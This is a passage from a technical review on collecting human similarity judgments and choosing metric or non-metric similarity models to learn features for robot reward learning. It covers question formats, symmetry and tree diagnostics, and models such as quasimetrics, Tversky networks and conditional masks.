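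| Tian and colleagues, real robot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Yes, new images | Yes | No reward | Partly |

The evidence is best for new behaviours, and fairly good for new rewards if they depend on features that influenced the similarity answers. For new people, the only reward test is the one with ten users who all knew the two features.

The entry is "partly" because some tests changed the type of question. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models on odd-one-out answers, and the models also became better at predicting similarity ratings and arrangements of pictures on a screen. But those tests measured similarity, not reward. The 2026 vision study by Daggett and colleagues deliberately varied the context, but it didn't measure reward either.

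### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained features on similarity answers from different contexts and then compared them on the same reward test. The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues used would suit such an experiment. One group of people could watch the robot carry fragile cups while another watched it work around an open laptop, and both groups could then answer the same pick-two queries. The researchers would not name any features. They would train one embedding on each group's answers and a third on an equal mixture, using the same number of answers for each embedding.

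A new group would then give preferences that depend on height, on laptop distance or on both. Each person's answers could test all three embeddings, so differences between people wouldn't affect the comparison. Comparing two embeddings trained on separate halves of one group's answers would show how much performance varies by chance.

If all three embeddings supported the rewards equally well, context effects would matter little for this use, even if the two groups often disagreed about similarity. If the cup group's embedding failed on laptop preferences and the laptop group's failed on height, it would be unsafe to base features on a single context. Testing the mixture would show whether pooling contexts solves the problem. Measuring only preference accuracy could miss a serious failure, as it did for the robot that fed patients, so the researchers should also let the robot act on each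 reward.

An easy first step would be to simulate a person who ignores any feature that varies by less than 30% of its range within a query. If a feature's values are spread evenly, the person would ignore it in about 22% of random queries, and the other 78% could still be used to learn it. A feature that rarely changes, such as a burner that is almost always off, would be much harder to learn.

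## How should similarity questions be asked?

Some question formats only allow answers that are consistent with a metric. For example, when people arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, the distances between the pictures obey every metric rule, however people judge similarity. To test whether a metric describes someone's judgments, a researcher needs a format that allows answers that break those rules. Such formats usually yield fewer comparisons per minute.

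### What each format can reveal

In a sorting task, people divide items into piles of similar ones. If A shares a pile with B, and B with C, then A also shares a pile with C. So if we count two items as 0 apart when they share a pile and 1 apart when they don't, the distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, and so does their average over many people. Sorting therefore can't reveal violations of the triangle inequality. It can't reveal asymmetry either, because sharing a pile has no direction. Sorting is quick, but *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) cites a comparison with 40 sounds in which ratings of pairs were more reliable and accurate.

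Ratings can reveal asymmetry if the question names one item as the subject and the other as the referent. They can also violate the triangle inequality, once the researcher has chosen a rule for converting them into distances. But 100 trajectories form 4,950 pairs, and *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) warns that people may change their rating strategy during a long session. *A Psychophysics Paradigm for the Collection and Analysis of Similarity Judgments* (2022) notes that ratings of isolated pairs can't reveal context effects.

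Pick-two queries show a person three items and ask which two are most similar. *Human alignment of neural network representations* mentions that this format doesn't require everyone to interpret a scale in the same way, which is an advantage. The queries can't reveal asymmetry, because no item is the reference. The person compares all three pairs, so a researcher also can't isolate a third item's influence on how similar the other two seem. Contradictions appear only as cycles across several queries, such as when a person judges one pair more similar than a second, the second more similar than a third, and the third more similar than the first.

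Anchored queries can reveal more because a researcher can test symmetry by asking about the same three items with a different reference, and can look for circular choices by comparing several options with one reference. But each answer gives only one comparison.

Ranking is a faster version of the anchored query. In *A Psychophysics Paradigm*, people see a reference surrounded by eight items and click on them from most to least similar. Each ranking implies 28 comparisons, and people complete 111 rankings in about an hour, so a comparison takes just over a second. Some trials share a reference and two of the options but differ in the other six, to test whether the other six affect how people order those two. In an experiment with 37 animal names, the effect was negligible.

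Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, measured how much time larger displays save per comparison. Online workers saw a photograph of a dish beside a grid of other dishes and marked the ones that would taste most similar. Marking 4 of 16 dishes took a median of 9.6 seconds and gave 48 comparisons, because each marked dish was judged more similar than each of the 12 unmarked ones. Marking 1 of 4 took 3.6 seconds and gave three comparisons. The larger grid therefore took 0.2 seconds per comparison and the smaller one 1.2.

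With a dollar's worth of answers, the map from the larger grid contradicted 23% of the comparisons in a reference map built from all the data, and the map from the smaller grid contradicted 47%. But in simulations, each comparison from a grid was less useful than one chosen at random, partly because some items appear in the answers much more often than others. Grids would probably save less time with trajectories than with photographs, because a person has to watch each trajectory.

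| Format | Asymmetry | Triangle inequality | Context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | No | No | Only by changing the whole set |
| Rating one pair | Yes, with directional wording | Yes, given a conversion law | No |
| Pick-two | No | Only if answers are circular | Only through circles |
| Anchored, two options | Yes, by changing the reference | Only if answers are circular | Yes, through circles around one reference |
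| Ranking or grid | Yes, by changing the reference | Only if answers from different trials are circular | Yes, by changing the other options |

A single ranking or grid can't record circular judgments, so these formats are best for building a map with little effort after other questions have shown that a distance is a reasonable description of similarity.

### A check for symmetry

Victor and colleagues base their symmetry index on three anchored questions about each set of three items. For trajectories A, B and C, the questions are:

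- Is B more similar to A than C is?
- Is C more similar to B than A is?
- Is A more similar to C than B is?

If a person usually answers yes to all three questions, or usually answers no to all three, the answers form a circle like the one described earlier for the bird photographs. Any mixture of yes and no is compatible with symmetry.

A few answers can't settle which way a person leans, so the index works with probabilities. Let b be the probability that the person would say yes to a question more than half the time if we could ask it indefinitely. Suppose that before we have any answers, every share of yes answers from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Then b starts at 1/2. It rises to 7/8 after two yeses, falls to 1/8 after two noes, and stays at 1/2 after one of each. The probability that the three leanings are compatible with symmetry is

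S = 1 − b₁ · b₂ · b₃ − (1 − b₁) · (1 − b₂) · (1 − b₃)

The first product is the probability that the person leans towards yes on all three questions, and the second is the probability that they lean towards no on all three. The table applies the formula to someone who answers each question twice.

| Yes answers to the three questions | S | Natural logarithm of S |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.75 | −0.29 |
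| 2, 2 and 0 | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 0.61 | −0.50 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 0.33 | −1.11 |

Even a perfect circle leaves a one-in-three chance that the person's real leanings are symmetric, so a single set is only weak evidence. The symmetry index is the average of the last column over all sets. Victor and colleagues fit the starting assumption to the data instead of treating all shares as equally likely, but this usually made little difference in their simulations.

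With so few answers per question, the index can't reach zero even for a perfectly consistent person. A fairer standard is the index recalculated after reversing all the answers to some randomly chosen questions. This keeps the answers to each question as decisive as before but removes any relation between questions. If every set in the real data looked like the second row of the table, the reversal would make about a quarter of the sets circular, and the index would fall from −0.12 to about −0.37. If the real answers score no better than the reversed ones, they are no evidence of a symmetric similarity.

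### Checks for a tree

A set of answers that passes the symmetry check also fits some metric, for the reason given earlier about rankings. Victor and colleagues therefore test whether the answers fit a tree, a more specific kind of metric, instead of testing the triangle inequality. They have an index for each of two types of tree.

In an ultrametric tree, the items are at the tips of the branches, and the distance between two items depends on how far back their branches join. Two photographs of the same person might join first, then photographs of people of the same age, and finally all the photographs. Among any three items, the two largest distances are equal, so the person should be split exactly evenly on one of the three questions. No amount of data can prove an exact tie, so the index measures how well the data fit such a tree if a very small share of questions are allowed to be ties.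 It is zero without data, and positive values favour the tree.

An additive tree measures distance along the branches. It allows branches of different lengths and requires less equality. For any four items, there are three ways to divide them into two pairs and add up the two distances, and the two largest sums must be equal. Four trajectories at the corners of a square break this rule:

| | Near the laptop | Far from the laptop |
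|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | A | B |
| High over the table | D | C |

If each side of the square is 1, the diagonals add up to 2.83 and each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2, so there is only one largest sum. Anchored answers can show this without numbers. Of B, C and D, C is the least similar to A, and the least similar pair is B and D. These two facts rule out an additive tree. The index averages the evidence over sets of four items, and its value without data is −0.41.

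The index behaved as expected for visual textures, which were grids of black and white squares with patterns along the rows or the columns. Textures that varied in only one of these ways fitted an additive tree better than a set of the same size that combined both. The full set of 24 face photographs didn't fit an ultrametric tree, but the eight photographs within each age group did. Only two people judged the faces, so this result is more a demonstration of the method than a finding about faces.

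The brightness experiment, in which three people compared grey disks, shows how context can add a dimension. When the disks' surrounds were all black or all white, the answers fitted an additive tree well, as they should if brightness varies along a line. When the set mixed black and white surrounds, the fit was worse and differed between people.

A very good fit to a tree could be a problem for reward learning. A line is the simplest additive tree, so if the trajectories vary in both height and laptop distance, a close fit may mean that people judged similarity by only one of the two features.

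### Spending 1,000 questions

Suppose a researcher can ask 1,000 questions about robot trajectories and wants to test for asymmetry and context effects as well as train a map. One reasonable division is:

| Use | Questions |
|---|---|
| Different anchored questions with two options | 300 |
| The same 300 with a third item added | 300 |
| Exact repeats of 40 of the first 300 | 40 |
| The same 40 sets of three with the reference swapped | 160 |
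| Cycle tests | 192 |
| Practice | 8 |

At 20 seconds a question, this takes about five and a half hours, so it needs several sessions or several people. The same person has to answer a question and all its variants.

**Repeats and swaps.** Each of the 40 sets provides three questions, one for each reference, and the person answers each of these 120 questions twice, presented identically both times. One question in each set is already among the first 300, so it needs only one repeat, while the other two need two answers each. If people change their answer on more than about a quarter of the 120 questions, many of the options are probably too alike to tell apart, and the researcher should choose more distinct trajectories before drawing any conclusion from the other tests. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the same point about preferences in *Improving through Interaction*, saying that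 users give noisier rankings when trajectories look similar.

If the repeats are consistent, the researcher can calculate the symmetry index for the 40 sets. A score well above that of the reversed answers suggests that a symmetric similarity describes these judgments. A score near or below it suggests that the reference matters, in which case the rest of the data should come from pick-two queries.

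The second block tests whether an option moves up or down when a similar one appears beside it. The person sees the same reference and two options as before, plus a third option, and ranks all three. The third is a slight variation of one of the original two, which is picked by coin flip. Only the order of the original two counts, so the result can't come from people choosing the new option in place of the one it resembles.

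Detecting a shift of five percentage points, about the size of the average shift that Evers and Lakens found in choices, would normally take a lot of data. If separate people answered the two versions, and each option won about half the time, the standard error of the difference with 300 answers per version would be

√(0.25/300 + 0.25/300) = 0.041

A shift of 0.05 is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance often produces. The researcher would need about 1,560 answers to each version to have an 80% probability of detecting a shift of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

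Comparing each person with themselves is much more efficient, because only the changed answers matter. Suppose people reverse their order in 30 of the 300 pairs (10%). If the third item has no effect, about 15 should change in favour of the option it resembles and 15 against. A five-point shift would make the difference 15 pairs, with 22 or 23 changes in one direction and 7 or 8 in the other. By chance, at least 21 of the 30 changes would go in the same direction, whichever it was, about 4% of the time. With a real shift of five points, the result would reach that threshold about 80% of the time.

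The test weakens as answers become noisier. If people change 60 answers instead of 30, a difference of 15 is 1.9 standard deviations, just short of significance. Attraction in some questions could also cancel out the opposite effect in others, so the researcher should also check whether people change their answers more often when the third item appears than in exact repeats. With these numbers, this check would reliably detect only a rise of about ten percentage points or more.

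A clear shift means that the map depends on which trajectories appear together, so the remaining questions should vary those groupings as much as possible. If there is no shift and the answers are stable, third items of this kind probably have little consistent effect on how people judge these trajectories.

The cycle tests use eight sets, each with one reference and three options, A, B and C. For each pair of options, the person is asked eight times which is more similar to the reference, which takes 8 · 3 · 8 = 192 questions in total. A set counts as circular if the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A at least six times out of eight each, or does the same in the opposite direction. Someone with no preference would meet this standard in 0.6% of sets, so the chance of at least one false alarm in eight sets is about 5%. Someone who gives each circular answer 90% of the time would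 meet it in 89% of sets, but someone who does so 75% of the time would meet it in only 31%.

Circles are likely only among nearly tied options, so the researcher should choose these sets last, once a first map shows which options are about equally far from a reference. One circular set is good evidence that no distance can fit that person's judgments of those options. If the researcher finds none, circles might still exist, but they are probably too rare or too weak to distort the map much.

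Because so many of these 1,000 questions are repeats, they train a map less well than 1,000 different questions would. They make most sense as a pilot, before a larger group answers less demanding questions.

### Naming the respect

A more direct way to reduce context effects is to tell people what to compare. "Which two trajectories carry the mug at the most similar height?" leaves people less freedom than "Which two are most similar?", although people still consider other properties when told which ones to compare. But the designer has to know the features already. A computer can measure height from the trajectory, so asking about height may add only the person's sense of which differences in height are noticeable.

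Answers to named and open questions can agree well when the designer chooses good properties. *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* compared ratings of five named material properties with open similarity judgments of the same materials. The two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.81, so each accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. The remaining third could be noise or properties that weren't among the five, and a designer who asked only the named questions couldn't tell which.

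One compromise is to name a setting, such as the table of fragile cups or the open laptop, and then ask the open question. The answers would still depend on the setting, but the researcher would choose the settings and could make sure each is represented. This is better for finding unforeseen features than asking about named features, but it only works if the designer thinks of a setting in which the feature matters.

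### Asking about one feature at a time

If the designer does have a list of features, people can teach how the importance of each one depends on context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call the result a calibrated feature. It adjusts the value of an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, based on everything else about the situation. When the stove is off, the adjusted value should be the same at every distance.

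People teach the robot this adjustment by comparing two situations and choosing the one in which it better respects a particular feature. For laptop distance, a person might choose a robot holding an empty mug over one holding a full mug close to the laptop. For stove distance with the stove off, the person can answer that the two are equivalent. The Bradley-Terry model predicts these answers from the adjusted values, just as it predicts preferences from rewards. An answer of "equivalent" counts as half a vote for each situation, so the training loss for that answer is lowest when the adjusted values are equal. Training therefore flattens a feature where it doesn't matter. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted features, with weights learned from ordinary preference queries.

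Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated people and a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil. They compared it with networks that learned a shared representation from the preferences of 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated users. The calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries, and were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 queries. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features of a task, because the teaching questions then had to cover all three. The method also had an advantage in the easier experiment because it was given the feature to ask about.

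Twelve real people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from the stove. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones after as few as 25 questions. Ratings improved with 50 questions and levelled off between 50 and 100. Only six of the twelve shared a general preference about distance from a person, and seven about the stove, which suggests that pooling different people's answers could hide disagreements. The study measured people's opinions of the learned features but did not test how a robot behaved with them.

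These questions avoid combining several respects into one judgment, and they make context something to learn. However, they work only with features people can understand. In the simulations, where the stove's heat varied continuously, the method also failed to learn that stove distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame random sampling, which produced too few questions about such cases.

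### Preferences with reasons

People can also name the respect themselves. Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each preference, such as "because the cube is larger", and use it to decide which part of an embedding should explain the choice. A language model turns the reason into a direction ψ in the same space as the trajectories. The embedding of a trajectory then splits into a part along that direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

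φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is φ · θ, where θ represents the task description, so it also splits into two parts, one along the reason and a remainder. One training penalty pushes the part along the reason to predict the preference on its own. A second, in the simpler version of the method, is the squared difference between the two trajectories' remainders, which discourages the remainder from explaining the choice. A third keeps the whole reward from moving into the part along the reason.

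Suppose ψ = (1, 0) stands for size and θ = (0.6, 0.8). If the person prefers A, at (3, 2), to B, at (1, 0), the rewards are 3.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Size contributes 1.2 of the 2.8 difference, and the remainder, which might be colour, contributes 1.6. Ordinary preference training would accept this because A has the higher reward. Here the remainder adds a penalty of 1.6² = 2.56, which training reduces by bringing the second coordinates of A and B closer together.

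The table shows how often each method gave the preferred trajectory the higher score in the cube-picking task after Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours. All three methods trained on several tasks at once, and the larger cube was red in some and blue in others.

| Training | Preferences only | Reasons as an extra label | Reasons as a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 60% | 62% | 82% |
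| Four tasks | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| Two tasks, camera images | 17% | 29% | 71% |
| Four tasks, camera images | 53% | 81% | 96% |

With two tasks and numerical input, adding reasons as an extra label barely helped, so the gain came from using them to restrict what could explain the choice. People may not need to explain every answer. With reasons for only a quarter of the preferences, accuracy in the two-task setting was still 78%. Replacing the single reason with 16 different phrasings raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

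All the preferences and reasons in these experiments were synthetic, and nearly all the reasons were accurate by design. Real people may give a convenient reason instead of their actual one, and training would then push the reward towards the wrong feature. People also can't name a feature they overlook, such as the state of a stove that is always off.

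## Which similarity models can replace a distance?

If a person's answers are reliably asymmetric or circular, a researcher can replace the distance with a model that allows such answers. Most alternatives still give each ordered pair a fixed score s(a, b), which may differ from s(b, a). No fixed score can reproduce the students' choices in the wedge experiment, where they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A for the same target. In a model of those choices, an option's score must also depend on the option it is compared with.

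The replacement must also produce a representation that the reward learner can use. *SIRL* gives the learner one point φ(A) for each behaviour, while some alternatives produce two points, a set of points or a list of features.

### Scores that depend on direction

The score that Attarian and colleagues fitted to the bird choices, z_qᵀ W z_r, is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each item's numbers when the other item stays fixed. Any table of weights W is the sum of a symmetric part and a part K that changes sign when the two items swap places. The difference between the two directions is therefore

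s(q, r) − s(r, q) = 2 · z_qᵀ K z_r

If each item has six numbers, the symmetric part has 21 adjustable weights and K adds 15.

K can produce patterns that a bias for each item can't. Suppose that z has two numbers, the symmetric part is zero, and K makes the score equal to the sine of the angle from the query to the reference. Suppose also that three birds, A, B and C, lie 120 degrees apart on a circle. The score is then 0.87 from A to B and −0.87 from A to C, so B is the better match for A. Likewise, C is the better match for B, and A for C. No symmetric similarity can fit all three of these preferences, with or without item biases.

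A more general version trains one network f for queries and another network g for references, and uses the dot product f(q) · g(r) as the score. A reward learner could take the outputs of both networks, which keeps all the information but doubles the number of inputs. With the bilinear score, if z comes from a fixed network and people's answers train only W, z contains no information from those answers. The reward learner would then need the transformed lists Wz and Wᵀz instead.

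### Distances without symmetry

A quasimetric keeps the triangle inequality but drops symmetry. For example, in the mountains, the climb from a hut to a summit takes longer than the descent, but going through a third point is never quicker than taking the quickest route.

*An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) constructs a quasimetric by measuring the arrow from φ(x) to φ(y) with a learned norm, which can give an arrow and its reverse different lengths. That norm is a neural network with many weights of its own. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, propose a formula that needs none. They divide the coordinates into groups. Wherever a coordinate is greater in y than in x, they mark the interval between the two values on a line. The distance from x to y is the length that each group's intervals cover, counting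 overlaps once, summed over the groups:

d(x, y) = Σᵢ length of ⋃ⱼ [xᵢⱼ, max(xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ)]

For example, suppose there is a single group, with x at (0, 1, 3) and y at (2, 4, 2). From x to y, the intervals run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 4. Together they cover a length of 4, so the distance is 4. From y to x, only the third coordinate increases, from 2 to 3, so the distance is 1.

A version with one extra weight can represent any quasimetric on a finite set exactly. The construction gives each item x a coordinate −d(x, z) for every item z in the set. From x to y, that coordinate increases by d(x, z) − d(y, z). By the triangle inequality, this increase can't exceed d(x, y), and it equals d(x, y) when z is y, so the greatest increase in any coordinate is d(x, y). The construction needs as many coordinates as there are items, so it doesn't guarantee that a map with six coordinates can represent the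 quasimetric exactly.

Wang and Isola tested their formula on 685,230 web pages, where the distance from one page to another depends on the links one has to follow. On pairs held back for testing, its squared error was 0.0011. The best symmetric distance had an error of 0.0176. The best model that takes the dot product of two separate networks' outputs had an error of 0.0481, even though such models can in principle represent any function. However, web links are one-way, and nobody has shown that human similarity has the same structure.

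The triangle inequality also matters less for similarity questions than for links. Adding a large enough constant to every distance between different items repairs any violation, as it does for symmetric distances. With enough dimensions, a quasimetric can therefore fit the same anchored answers as any other fixed asymmetric score. The inequality is more useful when the data are numbers, such as travel times. The reward learner receives φ(A), as it does from an ordinary distance.

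### Comparing sets of points

Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, represent each concept as a set of points. The distance from X to Y is the distance from the worst-matched point in X to its nearest neighbour in Y:

d(X, Y) = max over x in X of ( min over y in Y of d(x, y) )

Mathematicians call this the directed Hausdorff distance. If the points for "dog" all lie within the set for "animal", the distance from dog to animal is zero. The distance from animal to dog is positive, because some of the animal points are far from any dog point. (Kaushik and Thompson give these two results the wrong way round, but their formula implies this order.)

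They tested the function on countries. ChatGPT supplied 50 phrases about each country, and the language model BERT converted each phrase to 768 numbers. They then collected ratings from 198 people on 334 ordered pairs. The function's asymmetries correlated more strongly with people's than an earlier probabilistic model's did. Asking ChatGPT for everything great about a country gave the best match to the asymmetries, while a neutral prompt gave the best match to similarity overall.

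Each ordered pair had only about 11 ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale, the difference between the average ratings for a pair's two orders has a standard error of 8.5 points. Earlier studies suggest a real asymmetry of 3 points at most, so much of what the function had to predict was probably noise.

Kaushik and Thompson also aim to explain violations of the triangle inequality, but their distance obeys it. Every point in X has a point in Y within d(X, Y), and that point has one in Z within d(Y, Z), so d(X, Z) is at most the sum of the two. The function is therefore a kind of quasimetric, and only the conversion from distance to similarity can introduce violations. Their test of the multiplicative rule has the sign reversed, so it counts triplets that satisfy the rule as violations.

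A second function swaps the maximum and the minimum to measure overlap. Kaushik and Thompson combine the two functions to predict which pairs people find both very similar and very different, and report an R² of 0.965. But the prediction and the human measure both average about 1, so R² would be high even for a poor model if the regression had no intercept.

Sets would suit robot behaviour in one way, since a trajectory consists of many states. A short trajectory that follows part of a longer one would be at distance zero from it, but the longer one would be at some distance from the short one. The reward learner would have to combine all the points, for example by scoring each one and adding the scores. A set doesn't record the order of its points, which matters if the robot should fill the mug before carrying it.

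### Tversky's features in a neural network

The contrast model compares the features two items share with the features only one of them has. An item either has a feature or lacks it, so a small change to the item usually leaves the score unchanged, which means the gradient is zero and can't guide training. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) solves most of this problem by representing both items and features as vectors.

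Each feature k has a learned vector f_k. An item a has the feature if the dot product a · f_k is positive, and the size of the dot product is the amount of the feature it has. The saliences in the contrast model then become sums:

f(A ∩ B) = Σ Ψ(a · f_k, b · f_k), over the features that both items have

f(A − B) = Σ a · f_k, over the features that only a has

Ψ combines the two amounts, for instance as their product, mean or minimum. Doumbouya and colleagues also give an alternative formula for the difference, which adds up how much more of each shared feature a has than b. Training adjusts the item vectors, the feature vectors and the three weights θ, α and β. With six-dimensional vectors and ten features, the model has 63 more weights than a plain distance.

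The table gives the amounts of three features in three trajectories.

| | Stays low | Moves slowly | Keeps the mug level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A and B share only slowness, and the product of their amounts is 3. A's distinctive feature has a salience of 3 and B's has a salience of 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

- A to B: 3 − 0.8 · 3 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.4
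- B to A: 3 − 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 3 = 1.6

A's similarity to C is also 1.6, so C is the better match for A. Likewise, A is the better match for B, and B for C. Tversky's model can't produce this cycle when saliences are fixed and additive, because it then amounts to a distance plus a term for each item. The neural version can, because two items may have different amounts of a feature they share.

The function still has jumps. If A's levelness rises from zero to just above zero, levelness is no longer distinctive to B, and A's similarity to B jumps by 0.2. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so until A has the feature, this pair provides no training signal that acquiring it would change the score.

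Doumbouya and colleagues used the function to build a Tversky layer, a network layer that scores an input's similarity to a learned prototype of each category. An ordinary layer does the same with dot products. They first tested the Tversky layer on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single Tversky layer can compute XOR, which a single ordinary layer can't do, but only about 31% of more than 11,000 training runs reached full accuracy. The best combination of formulas for shared and distinctive features succeeded in 53% of its runs.

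They then replaced the last layer of an image classifier, with these results:

| Task and training | Ordinary layer | Tversky layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species, last layer only | 36.0% | 44.9% |
| Bird species, whole pretrained network | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Bird species, whole network from scratch | 61.3% | 65.7% |
| Handwritten digits, last layer only | 57.4% | 62.3% |

The gain for birds was 8.9 points when only the last layer was trained, and almost nothing when the whole pretrained network was. The Tversky layer has more weights than the ordinary one and can compute nonlinear functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of Tversky's theory, and adding a second ordinary layer might have helped as much.

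The last large test used GPT-2, a language model, on newspaper text and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. In models trained from scratch, Tversky layers reduced perplexity from 134 to 118 with 28% fewer weights. In a version that uses the same word vectors for input and output, they reduced it from 136 to 126 with 35% fewer weights. When that version started from a pretrained GPT-2, the ordinary model did slightly better than the Tversky model (19.99 against 20.46), and its score was the best of all. Doumbouya and colleagues chose the best of dozens of Tversky settings using the same validation scores they report, which favours the Tversky models.

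None of these tasks measured agreement with human similarity judgments. In the trained networks, α was greater than β, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts, and digits with high salience looked better formed. Both observations fit the theory, but a classifier's weights for inputs and prototypes are not evidence about how people compare two things. The evidence that this function describes human similarity still comes from older studies of the contrast model.

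It is attractive for reward learning because the reward could take the amounts a · f_k as inputs, and an engineer might be able to inspect them. Doumbouya and colleagues displayed the features of a small digit classifier as images. The features looked like pen strokes, whereas an ordinary layer's weights looked like texture. It is unknown whether features of a robot's movement would be as easy to recognize. The reward should also receive the negative amounts, because cutting them off at zero would give all trajectories that lack a feature the same value for it.

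### One map with a mask for each context

A fixed score can't follow answers that change with the setting, but one map can serve several settings if each has its own weights. Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), in *Conditional Similarity Networks*, multiply the coordinates by a list of non-negative weights m_c, called a mask, for each condition c:

d_c(A, B) = ‖m_c ∘ φ(A) − m_c ∘ φ(B)‖

The symbol ∘ means multiplying each coordinate by its own weight. The masks would be (1, 0.32) for the table of fragile cups and (0.32, 1) for the open laptop. Squaring them gives the weights of 1 and 0.1 from the earlier example, so the model fits the answers from both contexts. The reward learner uses φ before masking, with height and laptop distance both at full scale. Each new context adds only one weight per coordinate of φ.

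Veit and colleagues trained their networks on photographs of shoes, with 200,000 anchored comparisons for each of four conditions: type of shoe, intended wearer, heel height and fastening. The table shows the share of new comparisons each approach got wrong.

| Approach | Errors |
|---|---|
| One distance for all conditions | 23.7% |
| A separate network for each condition | 11.4% |
| One network, fixed masks | 10.8% |
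| One network, learned masks | 10.7% |

The comparisons came from product labels, so they contained none of the accidental errors people make or the features they overlook when judging similarity, and the condition was always known.

Another experiment by Veit and colleagues is closer to reward learning because it reused the features for a task that the comparisons did not cover. They froze most of each network and trained a new classifier on top to recognize 30 brands. With the original network, trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy was 54.0%. After training on the mixed comparisons, it was 49.1% without masks and 53.7% with them.

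Pooling answers from several contexts can preserve a feature that one context would hide, but contradictory answers also give the network conflicting training signals. Recording the context of each answer avoids most of the resulting damage. The experiment didn't include a network trained on only one condition, so it can't show whether pooling without masks is better or worse than using a single context.

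Sometimes nobody knows which respect people used. *Learning Similarity Conditions Without Explicit Supervision* (2019) deals with this by adding a branch to the network that computes how much each mask should count. The branch would need all three items for the model to reproduce the wedge choices, because if it received only the two being compared, each pair would still have a fixed similarity.

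The squaring rule that reproduced the wedge choices earlier already uses all three. It effectively weights each dimension by the gap between the two options and adds no adjustable weights.

*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) applies a related idea to text. Before comparing a source document with a target, the method removes the words that the source shares with a second source. The score therefore depends on which other documents are present, much as people tend to disregard properties that all the options share. The demonstration uses synthetic data, so it provides no evidence about human judgments.

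### Projection in place of distance

Quantum models of similarity represent items as subspaces, such as lines and planes through a common point. A vector ψ of length 1 represents the person's state of mind. To compare a with b, the model projects ψ onto the subspace for a, then projects the result onto the subspace for b. The similarity is the squared length of what remains:

s(a, b) = ‖P_b P_a ψ‖²

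The order of the two projections, P_a and P_b, can change the similarity. Epping and colleagues describe a 2013 version of the model that represents better-known things with larger subspaces. Suppose a plane represents China, a line at 45 degrees to it represents North Korea, and ψ is equally close to both. For one such ψ, North Korea's similarity to China is 0.25, but China's similarity to North Korea is 0.04.

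In their own study, each colour was a line and ψ was a mixture of the two colours shown, in proportions set by one weight per person. The similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between the lines if ψ coincides with the first colour, and the fourth power of the cosine if ψ coincides with the second. At 60 degrees these are 0.25 and 0.06. Each person's weight therefore sets the curve that converts angles into their ratings.

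| Model in three dimensions | Weights per person | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 767.5 | 279.4 |
| Distance with item biases | 9 | 600.7 | 252.0 |
| Projection | 0 | 1,520.9 | 501.0 |
| Projection with adjustable ψ | 1 | 658.6 | 235.6 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) combines the error with a penalty for each adjustable weight, and lower is better. With 324 ratings per person, each weight adds 5.8 points to the penalty. The nine biases give the closest fit but add 52 points, so the projection model has the lowest BIC. The comparison is not quite fair to the distance models, because they all used the same curve for everyone. Epping and colleagues didn't fit a distance model with one adjustable curve per person, which would be a fairer comparison.

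A line through the origin has no preferred direction, so φ and −φ represent the same item and a reward must give them the same score. The reward learner could use the products of pairs of coordinates, which don't change when every sign flips. Six coordinates give 21 products, including the squares.

### What recognition systems show about metrics

Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013) argue in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* that metric rules hold computer vision back. They reviewed 20 published results on a test of whether two photographs show the same person. The six most accurate systems were all non-metric. The best of them was right 93.3% of the time, against 85.7% for the best metric system. But the top three used outside data. Excluding those three, the best non-metric system was right 88.1% of the time.

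On a test with 101 kinds of object, the best non-metric system led 84.3% to 72.6% with 30 training images per category, but only 74.7% to 73.7% with 15. Scheirer and colleagues also checked three strong face recognition systems directly and found that all three violated the triangle inequality, though one of the best did so rarely.

Part of the explanation is that many recognizers compare a photograph with a model of a whole category, and the metric rules apply only to comparisons between items of the same kind. They don't apply to a reward either, since it scores one behaviour at a time. *SIRL* already allows for this by training the features with a distance and computing the reward from them with an unrestricted network.

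The review therefore supports a flexible final stage, but it isn't an argument against using a distance to learn features. Scheirer and colleagues point out that many good recognizers contain local metrics within a larger non-metric system. They also couldn't tell whether enforcing the rules had helped or hurt some of the metric systems.

### Choosing a model

A more flexible model can fit more of people's real judgments, but also more of their mistakes. The object recognition results suggest that flexibility helps less when data are scarce, and Veit and colleagues found that learned masks generally needed more comparisons than fixed ones. In the web experiment by Wang and Isola, unrestricted networks could represent any set of distances, but had more than twice the error of the interval formula on new pairs.

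A researcher should therefore start with a distance and add only what the diagnostic questions call for. The counts below assume a six-dimensional embedding.

| Finding | Model to try | Extra weights | Input for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some items seem close to every reference | Distance with item biases | 1 per item | φ, without the biases |
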